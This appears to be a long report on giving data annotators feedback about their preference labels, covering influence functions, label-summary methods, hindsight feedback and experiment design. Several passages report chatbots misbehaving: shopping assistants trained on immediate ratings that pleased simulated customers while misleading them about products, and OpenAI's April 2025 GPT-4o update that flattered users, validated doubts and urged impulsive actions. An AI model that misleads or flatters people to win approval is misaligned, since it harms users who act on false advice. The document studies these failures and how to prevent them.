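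Such comments can improve people's work. In 2012 Steven Dow and colleagues asked online workers to write reviews of six products they owned. Workers who received an expert's comments wrote better reviews than those who received none, but so did workers who only assessed their own writing. Some of the benefit may therefore come from stopping to think about the work, which costs less than hiring an expert.

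Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, studied what people learn from practice without corrections. Their 25 annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. They read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, that person used. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again from scratch. The organisers held a question session after the first 30 but discussed no examples. Nobody corrected the labels, because there were no agreed answers.

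The second time, annotators worked 11 per cent faster and were more certain of their answers. They kept only about 65 per cent of their earlier technique labels on average. Agreement between annotators rose only slightly, from 0.319 to 0.327, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts listed 3.27 possible consequences of giving in to the influence per dialogue, up from 2.28, while the non-experts still listed about 2.5.

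The researchers then used each round of labels to teach AI models the task, and tested the models on dialogues that the annotators had labelled between the two rounds. They scored each model by dividing the number of techniques that both it and the annotators had named by the number that either had named. DeepSeek-V3.2, given 30 examples, scored 0.521 with first-round labels and 0.536 with second-round labels. A small Llama model trained on the labels improved from 0.268 to 0.275. These results counted a technique as present if at least three of the five annotators had marked it. When two were enough, scores did not clearly differ between the rounds.

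The same annotators labelled the test set after the question session, so the second-round labels may have matched it better only because people had settled into habits by then. The study is good evidence that labels change with practice and that a model can learn the change, but weaker evidence that the annotators' judgement improved. The annotators' own reports also conflict. They felt more competent at recognising influence but rated their performance lower than before, which Markiewicz and colleagues interpret as growing awareness of their mistakes.

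No comparable experiment has shown what expert corrections would add for preference labels. Markiewicz and colleagues do cite a study of persuasion techniques in which annotators' behaviour changed considerably under supervision. The annotators may have judged better or learned what their supervisor wanted.

### A graph of the model's progress

In a method called TAMER, a person watches a program attempt a task and presses one button to reward it and another to punish it. The program learns to predict these reactions and picks the action it expects the person to like most. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people train a TAMER program better when they can see how it is doing.

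The researchers recruited 70 people online to train a program to play Tetris. Participants could train it as often as they liked over seven days, and the researchers analysed data from the 51 who took part properly. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar graph of how many lines the program had cleared in each game so far. A third saw a graph of how uncertain the program was about its moves.

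| Graph | Trainers | Feedback, compared with no graph | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | | 927 |
| Past performance | 16 | 165% more | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645 |

Both graphs seem to have made people give more feedback, though the evidence is weaker for the performance graph. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can only detect a change in the predicted direction. With tests that allow for a change in either direction, the chance of seeing so large a difference if the graph had no effect would be about 7 per cent for the performance graph and about 3 per cent for the uncertainty graph.

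The effect on the program's play is much less certain. According to the paper's summary, performance improved with the performance graph, but differences as large as those in the last column would occur about half the time if neither graph had any effect. The study therefore shows that a graph can get people to do more, but it doesn't show that they train a better program as a result.

Trainers could also lower the uncertainty shown on the graph without teaching the program anything. The researchers calculated uncertainty as a weighted sum of the distances between the current board and the three most similar boards that had already received feedback, with weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, nearest first. For distances of 10, 20 and 30, the uncertainty was 5.5 + 6 + 4.5 = 16. Pressing either button, right or wrong, added the current board to the list at a distance of zero. The three distances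 then became 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty fell to 6.

A follow-up by Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, tested whether meaningless feedback could explain the poor results. The researchers took the records of people who had seen no graph and added random rewards and punishments to a quarter of the moves that had received no feedback. Programs trained on these altered records ended up with about the same performance and average uncertainty as those in the uncertainty group. This makes the explanation plausible, but the match was poorer when the researchers followed uncertainty over time, and a simulation can't show what the real trainers were thinking.

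The same thing could happen with preference labels if annotators see a graph of how often the model flatters people and try to lower that number. Ranking annotators adds competition. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues report in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that telling trainers how their program compares with other people's can greatly affect their engagement. They also note that people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little later, so a brief trial may make any display look more effective than it is.

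Games make it unusually easy to see how feedback changes a program's behaviour. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained a program to play a bowling video game, and within 15 minutes every program matched or beat its trainer's average score. Each trainer could watch her own program respond, but an annotator shares her model with thousands of others, and a chatbot has no score as clear as a game's.

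### Collecting labels in rounds

Many developers alternate between collecting labels and training. They train the model on one batch of labels, then ask annotators to compare answers from the new version. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described doing this about once a week. The developer gets labels on the kind of answer the model gives now, rather than the kind it gave months ago. On that schedule, annotators wait only about a week between labelling and seeing an updated model.

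But she can't tell from the new answers what her own labels did. Suppose 1,000 annotators each judge 100 pairs a week, and after one week's training the share of answers that open with a compliment falls from 30 to 25 per cent. An annotator who reads 200 answers a week can expect about 60 compliments before the update and 50 after it. These counts vary by chance, so about one time in seven she will see no fall. If everyone contributed equally, her labels caused a thousandth of the change, or one fewer compliment in 20,000 answers.

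She also can't tell whether labels caused the change. The developer may have rewritten the guidelines, changed the prompts or added other training data in the same week. Unless someone tells her, she may not know the model is new.

A developer could show annotators a model's answers to the same prompt from before and after an update, making their combined effect on the model easier to see. Generating these answers costs little. Annotators should see them separately from their labelling work so that the answers don't bias their labels.

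To isolate the effect of one team's labels, the developer would have to train a second model without them and compare the two. Each additional team would require another training run, and doing this for every label would be impractical.

### Estimating what one label changed

Influence functions estimate the result of such a comparison without retraining the model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find data points that distort an estimate. For a preference label, the formula is

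influence = −(∇L)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ℓ is the reward model's loss on the label, which is high when the model gave the annotator's choice a low probability. L is the model's total loss on a separate set of test pairs, usually judged by experts. The slope ∇ is how much a loss rises or falls as each adjustable number in the model changes. H measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as those numbers move away from their trained values. If the influence is positive, giving the label more weight would make the model worse at predicting the experts' choices.

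The toy reward model from earlier has only one adjustable number, the weight w on compliments. Suppose it trains on 10,000 pairs, each with one answer that contains two compliments and one that contains none. Annotators pick the flattering answer exactly half the time, so w settles at zero. A label for the flattering answer then has a slope of −1, because raising w makes that choice more probable. In the test pair, an expert prefers an answer without compliments to one with three, which gives a slope of 1.5. H is 1, so

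influence = −(1.5 × −1)/1 = 1.5

By the expert's standard, the label is harmful, because removing it would lower the test loss by 1.5/10,000, or 0.00015, from 0.693.

An annotator could do little with that figure, and it might confirm her suspicion that her labels don't count. The combined effect of her labels is easier to understand. If she picked the flattering answer 500 times, removing those labels would lower the loss by about 0.075. The reward model would then give the expert's choice a 54 per cent chance of winning instead of 50.

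A real reward model has too many adjustable numbers to calculate H exactly. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines an existing approximation with a way of compressing each label's slope from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. With 100,000 labels, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for the earlier method. The researchers warn that the approximation error may grow with the size of the model.

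They first tested whether the method could find biased labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer answers. In a separate test, they flipped 4.17 per cent to favour flattering ones. Given a random flipped label and a random unflipped one, the method ranked the flipped label as more harmful 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for flattery. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the other statistical detectors were right about 60 per cent of the time.

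Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels. People checked the 100 labels it ranked most harmful and 100 chosen at random.

| Labels checked | Wrong | Correct | Answers equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 ranked most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

If a manager sent the first 100 labels in the ranking straight back to annotators as mistakes, at least 38 of those corrections would be wrong. The method is more useful for choosing which labels an expert should review. At $1 a check, finding a wrong label costs about $2 among the labels ranked most harmful, compared with nearly $8 among labels chosen at random. The saving will shrink as the reviewer moves down the ranking.

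The method's results depend on the test pairs. The researchers chose pairs in which the better answer was short, so the method searched for labels that pushed the model towards long ones. With test pairs from another data set, its success at finding the length bias fell from 80 to 62 per cent. As few as 50 suitable pairs were enough, which keeps the cost down, but whoever chooses them also decides whose labels count as harmful. If the pairs favour short answers, a sincere annotator who values detail would look like a source of bias.

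Min and colleagues then tested whether influence estimates could guide an annotator, using formulas in place of people. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who each scored answers by a weighted sum of ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Only their weights differed. Alice's weight was 1.04 for correctness and −0.33 for verbosity. Suppose one answer is a point higher on correctness, another is two points higher on verbosity, and they are otherwise equal. Alice would prefer the more correct answer by 1.04 + 0.66 = 1.70 points. If Bob gave both qualities a weight of 1, he would prefer the wordier answer by one point.

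Alice judged 432 pairs and Bob judged 8,218. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels, used Alice's pairs to sort his labels into helpful and harmful ones, and had a program adjust his weights to favour the helpful labels. On average across several versions of Bob, agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 per cent, but the reward model's accuracy on her pairs rose by only 2.2 per cent. A large change in an annotator's labels may therefore improve the model only slightly.

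A person would probably improve less than Bob did. He and Alice agreed on how correct and how wordy every answer was, but real annotators often disagree about that. The program also used all 8,218 influence estimates, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator would more realistically look at a few of her most and least helpful labels.

### Describing the labels in words

An annotator may learn more from a sentence like "your labels favour answers that never admit uncertainty" than from a list of influence estimates. Two methods can produce such sentences from a set of preference labels.

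Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the method in which an AI model labels answers by following written principles. They start with the labels and look for a short list of principles that would let an AI model reproduce as many of them as possible:

1. Show an AI model each pair and the annotator's choice, and ask for principles that could explain it.
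2. Group similar principles together.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Ask an AI model which answer each remaining principle favours in every pair, if it applies at all.
5. Keep the principles that were right more often than wrong, drop those that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs, and rank the rest by right answers minus wrong ones.

Suppose the principle "select the answer with more compliments" applies to 30 of 100 pairs and matches the annotators' choice in 21 of them. Its score is 21 − 9 = 12. A later version of the method, in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), uses an AI model to revise principles that are often wrong. The model receives examples of each principle's failures and successes and adds conditions or exceptions, so "select the shorter answer" might become "select the shorter answer unless the user asked for detail".

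On ordinary human labels, GPT-4o did about as well with a list of principles as without one. The model already shared most people's preferences, so its agreement with the labels is weak evidence that the principles explain them. A harder test used the same data with every label reversed. The model matched only 27 per cent of these labels without principles, and 66 per cent with principles derived from 65 other reversed labels. The principles had clearly captured something about the labels, but Findeis and colleagues point out that different lists of principles could fit the same data, so an annotator shouldn't treat a principle as the reason for her choice.

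Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the answers instead. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network breaks each difference into about four features from a set of 32. An AI model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature, and a second AI model checks that description against 300 other pairs. Finally, the researchers calculate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

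They applied this to seven data sets, including one from LMArena (a website where the public compares chatbots) and Community Alignment (a collection of conversations about values). The table gives some of the results.

| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
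| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

The HH-RLHF result is a good example of what annotators might want to know. Each of them may have had a sound reason to prefer a direct answer in a particular case, but together their labels could teach a model not to admit uncertainty when it should. No annotator could have noticed this from her own labels.

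The sustainability result shows how easily such a summary could mislead annotators. Three quarters of them identified as politically centrist or left-wing, so they probably had nothing against sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the topic wasn't relevant to those prompts. An annotator told only that her group disliked sustainability might start choosing answers that mention it, whether or not the user had asked about it. Each summary therefore needs a few example pairs next to it, and someone should read those pairs before annotators see them.

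Annotators' own explanations offer some support for the descriptions. In 5,000 pairs with written explanations, an AI model judged that at least one feature found by the method matched the annotator's reason 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random. The method can also describe individual annotators, at least their simple habits. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs, and a few conversations per person were enough to start improving predictions of individual choices.

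Movva and colleagues built the method for developers, and three machine-learning researchers, not annotators, judged whether its descriptions were helpful. Developers can act on a description without involving annotators. For example, the team reversed the 1,000 LMArena labels that most strongly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, which raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 9 to 46 per cent without harming its other abilities. Showing annotators a pattern makes more sense when the developer doesn't know whether it is a mistake, because annotators can say whether they meant it.

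Both methods describe the labels, but what a reward model learns from them may be different. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gets closer to showing what a model learned by describing features inside it. One responds to calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning, and another to ethical themes such as privacy and respect. These descriptions are too broad to help an annotator choose between two answers about a business plan. Even a precise description would cover only what the model learned to score highly, not whether users benefited.

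### When annotators learn to agree

All these methods can teach annotators to copy someone else's judgement instead of improving their own. The simulation with Alice and Bob couldn't have shown which of these happened, because it counted any agreement with Alice as an improvement in Bob.

Copying can make the data worse even when the person copied is a better judge. Suppose three annotators answer questions that have a right answer. Each is right 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so a majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time. A reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time then corrects them until they answer exactly as she would. The programme's quality figures would show an improvement, because each annotator is now more accurate and the rate at which any two agree has risen from 62.5 to 100 per cent. But the majority vote is now right only 80 per cent of the time,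 because the annotators no longer catch one another's mistakes.

Annotators may also defer to the model. Suppose careful annotators prefer the longer answer in 40 per cent of pairs, while the current reward model always scores it higher. If annotators can see the scores and follow them in 30 per cent of cases, the longer answer gets 0.7 × 40 + 30 = 58 per cent of the labels. The next reward model will learn that people prefer longer answers, and its scores will seem to confirm that annotators were right to defer. Showing the score therefore biases labels in the same way as a shortcut that many annotators share.

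A developer can prevent much of this by recording the annotator's choice before she sees anyone else's and training on that first choice. Corrections and summaries then affect only her later labels. Reviewers can also give a reason with each correction and let annotators challenge it, so that reviewers can discover their own mistakes. This matters most when a correction affects pay.

How closely an annotator should agree with the reviewer depends on her role. If her job is to apply the developer's guidelines on flattery, learning to predict the reviewer's judgments is close to learning the job. If the developer wants to know what she or her community finds helpful, a correction replaces the information the developer was paying for, so the reviewer should correct only misread instructions and factual mistakes. It can still be useful to show her a summary of her labels and ask whether she meant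 the pattern, without telling her to change it.

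## How to let annotators judge by later consequences

An annotator can read both answers carefully, follow the guidelines and still choose the one that does more harm. The flattering answer about the business plan harms the user later, when they borrow money for a plan with an obvious weakness. With hindsight feedback, the annotator judges an answer only after seeing its real or simulated consequences.

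### One piece of advice, judged twice

A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. One shopping assistant tells him that a $1,010 set has 8K. Another tells him that none of the sets do. An annotator reads both conversations and has to choose the better one, but like the customer, she can't see the specifications.

Suppose a purchase that meets the customer's requirement is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the annotator thinks the claim about the $1,010 set is true with probability t, she expects that advice to be worth t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1. At t = 0.9, this is 0.8, while the honest advice is worth 0 because the customer buys nothing. She will prefer the false claim whenever she thinks it is more likely true than false. If she then learns that the customer took home a 4K set, the false claim is worth −1 and she prefers the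 honest assistant.

Reading more closely wouldn't have changed her first choice, because nothing in the conversation revealed the lie. Training on such choices makes the problem worse, because a model can raise its score either by giving better advice or by sounding more convincing, which increases t. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines try to maximise it. When the annotator knows the outcome, t no longer matters, so sounding convincing doesn't raise the model's score.

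### Training on simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used a similar shop to test whether judging by outcomes produces a more honest model. Exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice would be costly and often unethical, so the researchers simulated the consequences:

1. A small chatbot advises a customer who has one firm requirement. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.
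2. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer and buys one of the products or none.
3. The larger model also simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement. In the researchers' theory, this simulation must not depend on what the chatbot claimed.
4. The larger model compares two such conversations, with their outcomes, and chooses the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices, either through a reward model or by direct preference optimisation.

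They collected 10,000 training pairs for each task and trained other chatbots on choices made before the outcome was known. They scored usefulness much as in the television example, except that they scored a suitable purchase as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, trained through a reward model. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

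| When the AI judge chose | Simulated customer's satisfaction | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the small chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate judgements produced a chatbot that almost always pleased its simulated customers and usually misled them.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios with one version, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

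| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by an amount well within chance, so a company that compared the two versions by asking customers for a rating straight after the conversation would have found them equally good. The second ratings differ by more than five standard errors. For the version trained on immediate judgements, first ratings had no detectable relationship with how useful the advice had been.

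People's judgements therefore improved when they learned the outcome. The experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from hindsight judgements made by annotators, because an AI made all the choices used in training. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the AI agreed with the majority every time. But with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be about 70 per cent. The participants were also paid $1.10 to play a customer for five minutes, and someone who had really wasted $1,010 might have judged more harshly.

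### When the simulated outcome is wrong

The researchers could easily simulate the outcome in the shop because they had a table of every product's features. No such table shows whether a business will fail. An annotator who judges by simulated outcomes relies on the assumptions about the world built into the simulator.

Liang and colleagues argue that some inaccuracy does little harm, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's mistakes. The small drop in usefulness with the weaker simulator, from 0.18 to 0.12, supports this. But a chatbot can learn to exploit a mistake that it can't influence. In the earlier example, flattering answers led to a bad outcome for 12 per cent of users and frank ones for 10 per cent. If the simulator underestimates the risk to encouraged users and puts the figure for flattering answers at 8 per cent, hindsight judgements will have a systematic error,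 favouring flattery on average.

Even a perfect simulator could mislead an annotator who sees only one outcome for each answer. If the true rate of bad outcomes is 10 per cent for the frank answer and 12 per cent for the other, both answers usually turn out the same way. When they don't, the frank answer does better only 55 per cent of the time, so the annotator would often mark down the better answer because of chance. Psychologists call this outcome bias. The developer can instead run the simulation many times and show her the rates. This leaves her less to judge, but she can still say whether a slightly lower risk is worth a much colder reply.

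The simulation may also leave out information the annotator needs. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight says that only the $950 one does. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain, not knowing that the other one would have saved $180. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which the judge learns about the chosen product but not about the others. To catch the error, an annotator would also need information about the alternatives.

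A simulation that stops too early can be worse than no simulation. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested how AI judges' scores for an agent's actions change as they see more of what follows. In one household task, the agent had to open a microwave before heating a mug. A judge that saw only the immediate result of each action scored opening the microwave at 0.18, lower than it had before seeing any result. The score rose to 0.66 once the judge saw the mug being heated, and to 0.76 when it saw the whole task. Frank advice about a business plan may also look pointless if the simulation ends with a disappointed user.

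*RLHS* shows mathematically how much a short simulation can miss. If each month's consequences count for 10 per cent less than the previous month's, a simulation of the first month leaves out up to 90 per cent of the total value at stake. A simulation of the first 11 months still leaves out up to 31 per cent.

Hindsight is easiest to use where someone can check the facts, as with product features, computer code or travel bookings. An annotation programme may not need a simulator for these, because it could give annotators the specification sheet or the result of running the code. The programme should record each annotator's choice before and after she sees the outcome. An answer that many annotators approve of at first and reject later is probably misleading, and the developer can look for others like it.

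### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which immediate approval and later judgement differed. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

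OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which resulted in a model that was "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes more serious behaviour than flattery, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

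According to the second account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

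The tests before release gave little warning. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

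The user trial had the same weakness as the new training signal. Both measured only what people liked at the time, so neither could reveal when people approved too readily. The shopping experiment's first ratings failed in the same way.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This change is the closest to hindsight feedback, but OpenAI doesn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction, and the second account's list of improvements doesn't include the change.

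The episode is weak evidence about paid annotators. The ratings OpenAI identified came from users, and the company didn't disclose how much its main reward signal depended on annotators' labels. If the signal depended heavily on those labels, annotators may have been restraining the flattery. The episode also doesn't show that users were careless, since many may have sincerely liked the replies they rated.

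It does suggest that a personal stake in an answer isn't enough. These users rated replies to their own questions, and their approval still helped make the model worse. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something that the measurements missed, but OpenAI went ahead with the release despite their doubts. Annotators who compare hundreds of answers, such as those on Project Lily, may also notice a change in tone early, which would help if someone asked them and acted on what they reported.

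### Letting users judge the answers they live with

Users know things that annotators don't, such as what they meant by a question and whether the answer worked. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. These comparisons cost the developer almost nothing, but nobody pays users to be careful. The developer also can't insert gold questions, because users write their own prompts.

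Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate how attentive each user is. The developer generates the two answers with models of unequal strength. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while users who click at random will pick it half the time. If attentive people prefer the stronger model in a share μ of cases, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, picks it with probability

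1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Like the Dawid–Skene method, this method works in rounds, refining its estimates of each user's attentiveness and of how attentiveness varies among users. With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74 per cent of the time, and a user with attentiveness η = 0.5 picks it 62 per cent of the time. Suppose half of all users are fully attentive and the rest click at random. If a user picks the stronger model 33 times out of 50, the odds are about 6 to 1 that she is attentive.

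Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They removed the fifth who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining choices. In one test, this model beat its untrained version on 67 per cent of prompts, compared with 63 per cent for a model trained on everyone's choices. Across four such tests, filtering raised this share by one to six percentage points. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and random users made the same pattern of choices.

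These results show more about the formula than about people, because a reward model made the attentive choices and the simulated careless users clicked at random, which real ones may not do. The formula also can't separate carelessness from a difference in taste. A group that picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly careless with μ = 1 and η = 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen expert labels, but this doesn't help with a user whose tastes differ from the experts'. If the stronger model is also the more flattering one, users who are swayed by flattery will look attentive.

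Users also give feedback in conversation, for example by complaining that an answer is wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such comments in two public collections of chats. In the conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, mostly negative. Praise was sometimes misleading, because some users praised a model for a harmful answer it should have refused. Training on answers rewritten in response to complaints improved a model's performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

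Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the complaints are useful and the tests are at fault. They had models revise 1,000 real answers, with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it, while a small model fixed it in 53 and 26 per cent. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one.

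The 89 per cent figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted a problem as fixed if the revision addressed the complaint, and one set of revisions had been written with access to the complaint. Human checks agreed only weakly with this measure on the real conversations (kappa 0.24), but much better on answers into which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors (0.81), and complaints helped there too. So there is fairly good evidence that users supply information an outside judge lacks. An annotator who compares the two revisions without seeing the complaint may make the same mistake as the AI judge.

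Complaints also need sorting before anyone trains a model on them. An AI model classified only 48 per cent of the complaints as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, the feedback is useful for answering that user but doesn't mean that everyone who asks for a pasta recipe should get a vegan one.

Complaints of this kind can contain hindsight, as when a user runs some code and reports that it failed. But advice about money or relationships usually can't be proved wrong until after the conversation has ended. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort their beliefs, values or actions than to other conversations. Severe cases were rare, with severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation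 in a thousand, but training on immediate ratings would make a model produce more of them.

### Asking again later

A developer could ask users a week or a year later whether an answer had helped them. The replies may well be informative, because people do act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

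Privacy is the first obstacle. To ask a user about a particular answer later, the developer must keep the conversation and a way to contact the user. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same chat. Showing annotators what happened to individual users would expose even more about them. The developer can limit this by asking for consent in advance and giving annotators only summaries, such as the share of people who regretted following one kind of advice.

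Many people will not reply to a follow-up survey, and those who do may differ from the rest. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, only 439 (37 per cent) completed another about a year later. If advice harms 10 per cent of users, and 20 per cent of those harmed answer the follow-up compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, the developer will find harm among only about 5 per cent of respondents. The study used a standard statistical correction, but any such correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out.

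People who do reply may not know that the advice harmed them. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the AI, and many regretted it at once. In about 50 others, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the AI had supported, and had apparently acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs. A follow-up question would catch the regretted messages, but many of the users with false beliefs would probably say they were satisfied.

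Even an accurate report of a bad outcome doesn't show that the answer caused it. A business can fail because of a recession, and people with weak plans may be more likely to ask for encouragement. The developer can separate the answer's effect from other causes by randomly assigning users to one of two answers that both seem acceptable, then comparing the groups' outcomes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this with chatbots that sought a personal relationship with users and chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots lifted users' mood more in the moment, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions and users' longer-term wellbeing didn't improve. Ratings from the first session alone would have favoured a chatbot with no lasting advantage.

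Such comparisons need many people. The flattery example requires 3,800 replies for each kind of answer, so if only 37 per cent of users reply, the developer must start with more than 10,000 users for each kind. A large chatbot company can do this, but an annotation supplier cannot because it has no access to the users.

A supplier could instead change the question it asks annotators. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that the wording of the preference question changed which AI advice ranked best, and it recommends prompting people to reflect and to take the other person's perspective. The supplier might ask an annotator which answer the user would be glad to have followed a year from now. This costs the supplier nothing and may make her think about the borrowed money as well as the compliments, but she would still be guessing. If the television assistant's lie is convincing, she will expect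 the customer to still be happy with his purchase next year.

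## How to test whether making annotators aware worked

If a programme starts telling annotators what their labels are for, its figures will probably change whether or not the message works, because annotators get faster with practice, guidelines change and some people leave. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators dropped about a third of their earlier technique labels within weeks, although nobody had corrected them. Everyone in that study followed the same schedule, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was learning. A programme can avoid this problem by giving the message to randomly chosen annotators and comparing them with the others over the same weeks.

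### Three groups, one set of pairs

The programme assigns each annotator at random to one of three groups. The first gets no message about the purpose of the labels. The second reads what kind of chatbot its labels will train and who uses that chatbot. The third reads the same message and gets a weekly summary, with example pairs, of what its labels reward. Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of the message, and comparing the last two gives the effect of adding feedback.

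Even the first group will know something about what its labels are for. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, the researchers told people comparing chatbot answers that their labels would appear only in aggregate, for research reporting. The first group should keep whatever information annotators get now and also read a neutral notice of the same length, perhaps about reporting technical faults, so that receiving a notice isn't itself a difference between the groups.

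Pay, guidelines and pairs should be the same for everyone. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did this with 3,000 tweets and five screen layouts. They randomly assigned 917 online annotators to a layout, and each person checked up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Every tweet got three labels under every layout, so the choice of tweets couldn't explain any difference. The rate at which annotators labelled tweets as hate speech ranged from 26.8 per cent, when both questions were on one screen, to 33.5 per cent, when they checked all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language.

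Each annotator should work either with the message or without it for the whole test. Testing each person both ways would be cheaper, but the message may keep affecting people after it is removed. In the ultimatum experiments, people kept their new habits after the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI.

### What to record

The main measure should be the error rate on gold questions, and the programme should commit to it before the trial starts. A programme that tests five unrelated measures at the 5 per cent level has a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one "effect" even if the message does nothing.

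Consistency is a useful second measure because the programme can test it on ordinary pairs, by repeating some with the answers swapped. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest repeating items in different words to check whether a judgement depends on the phrasing.

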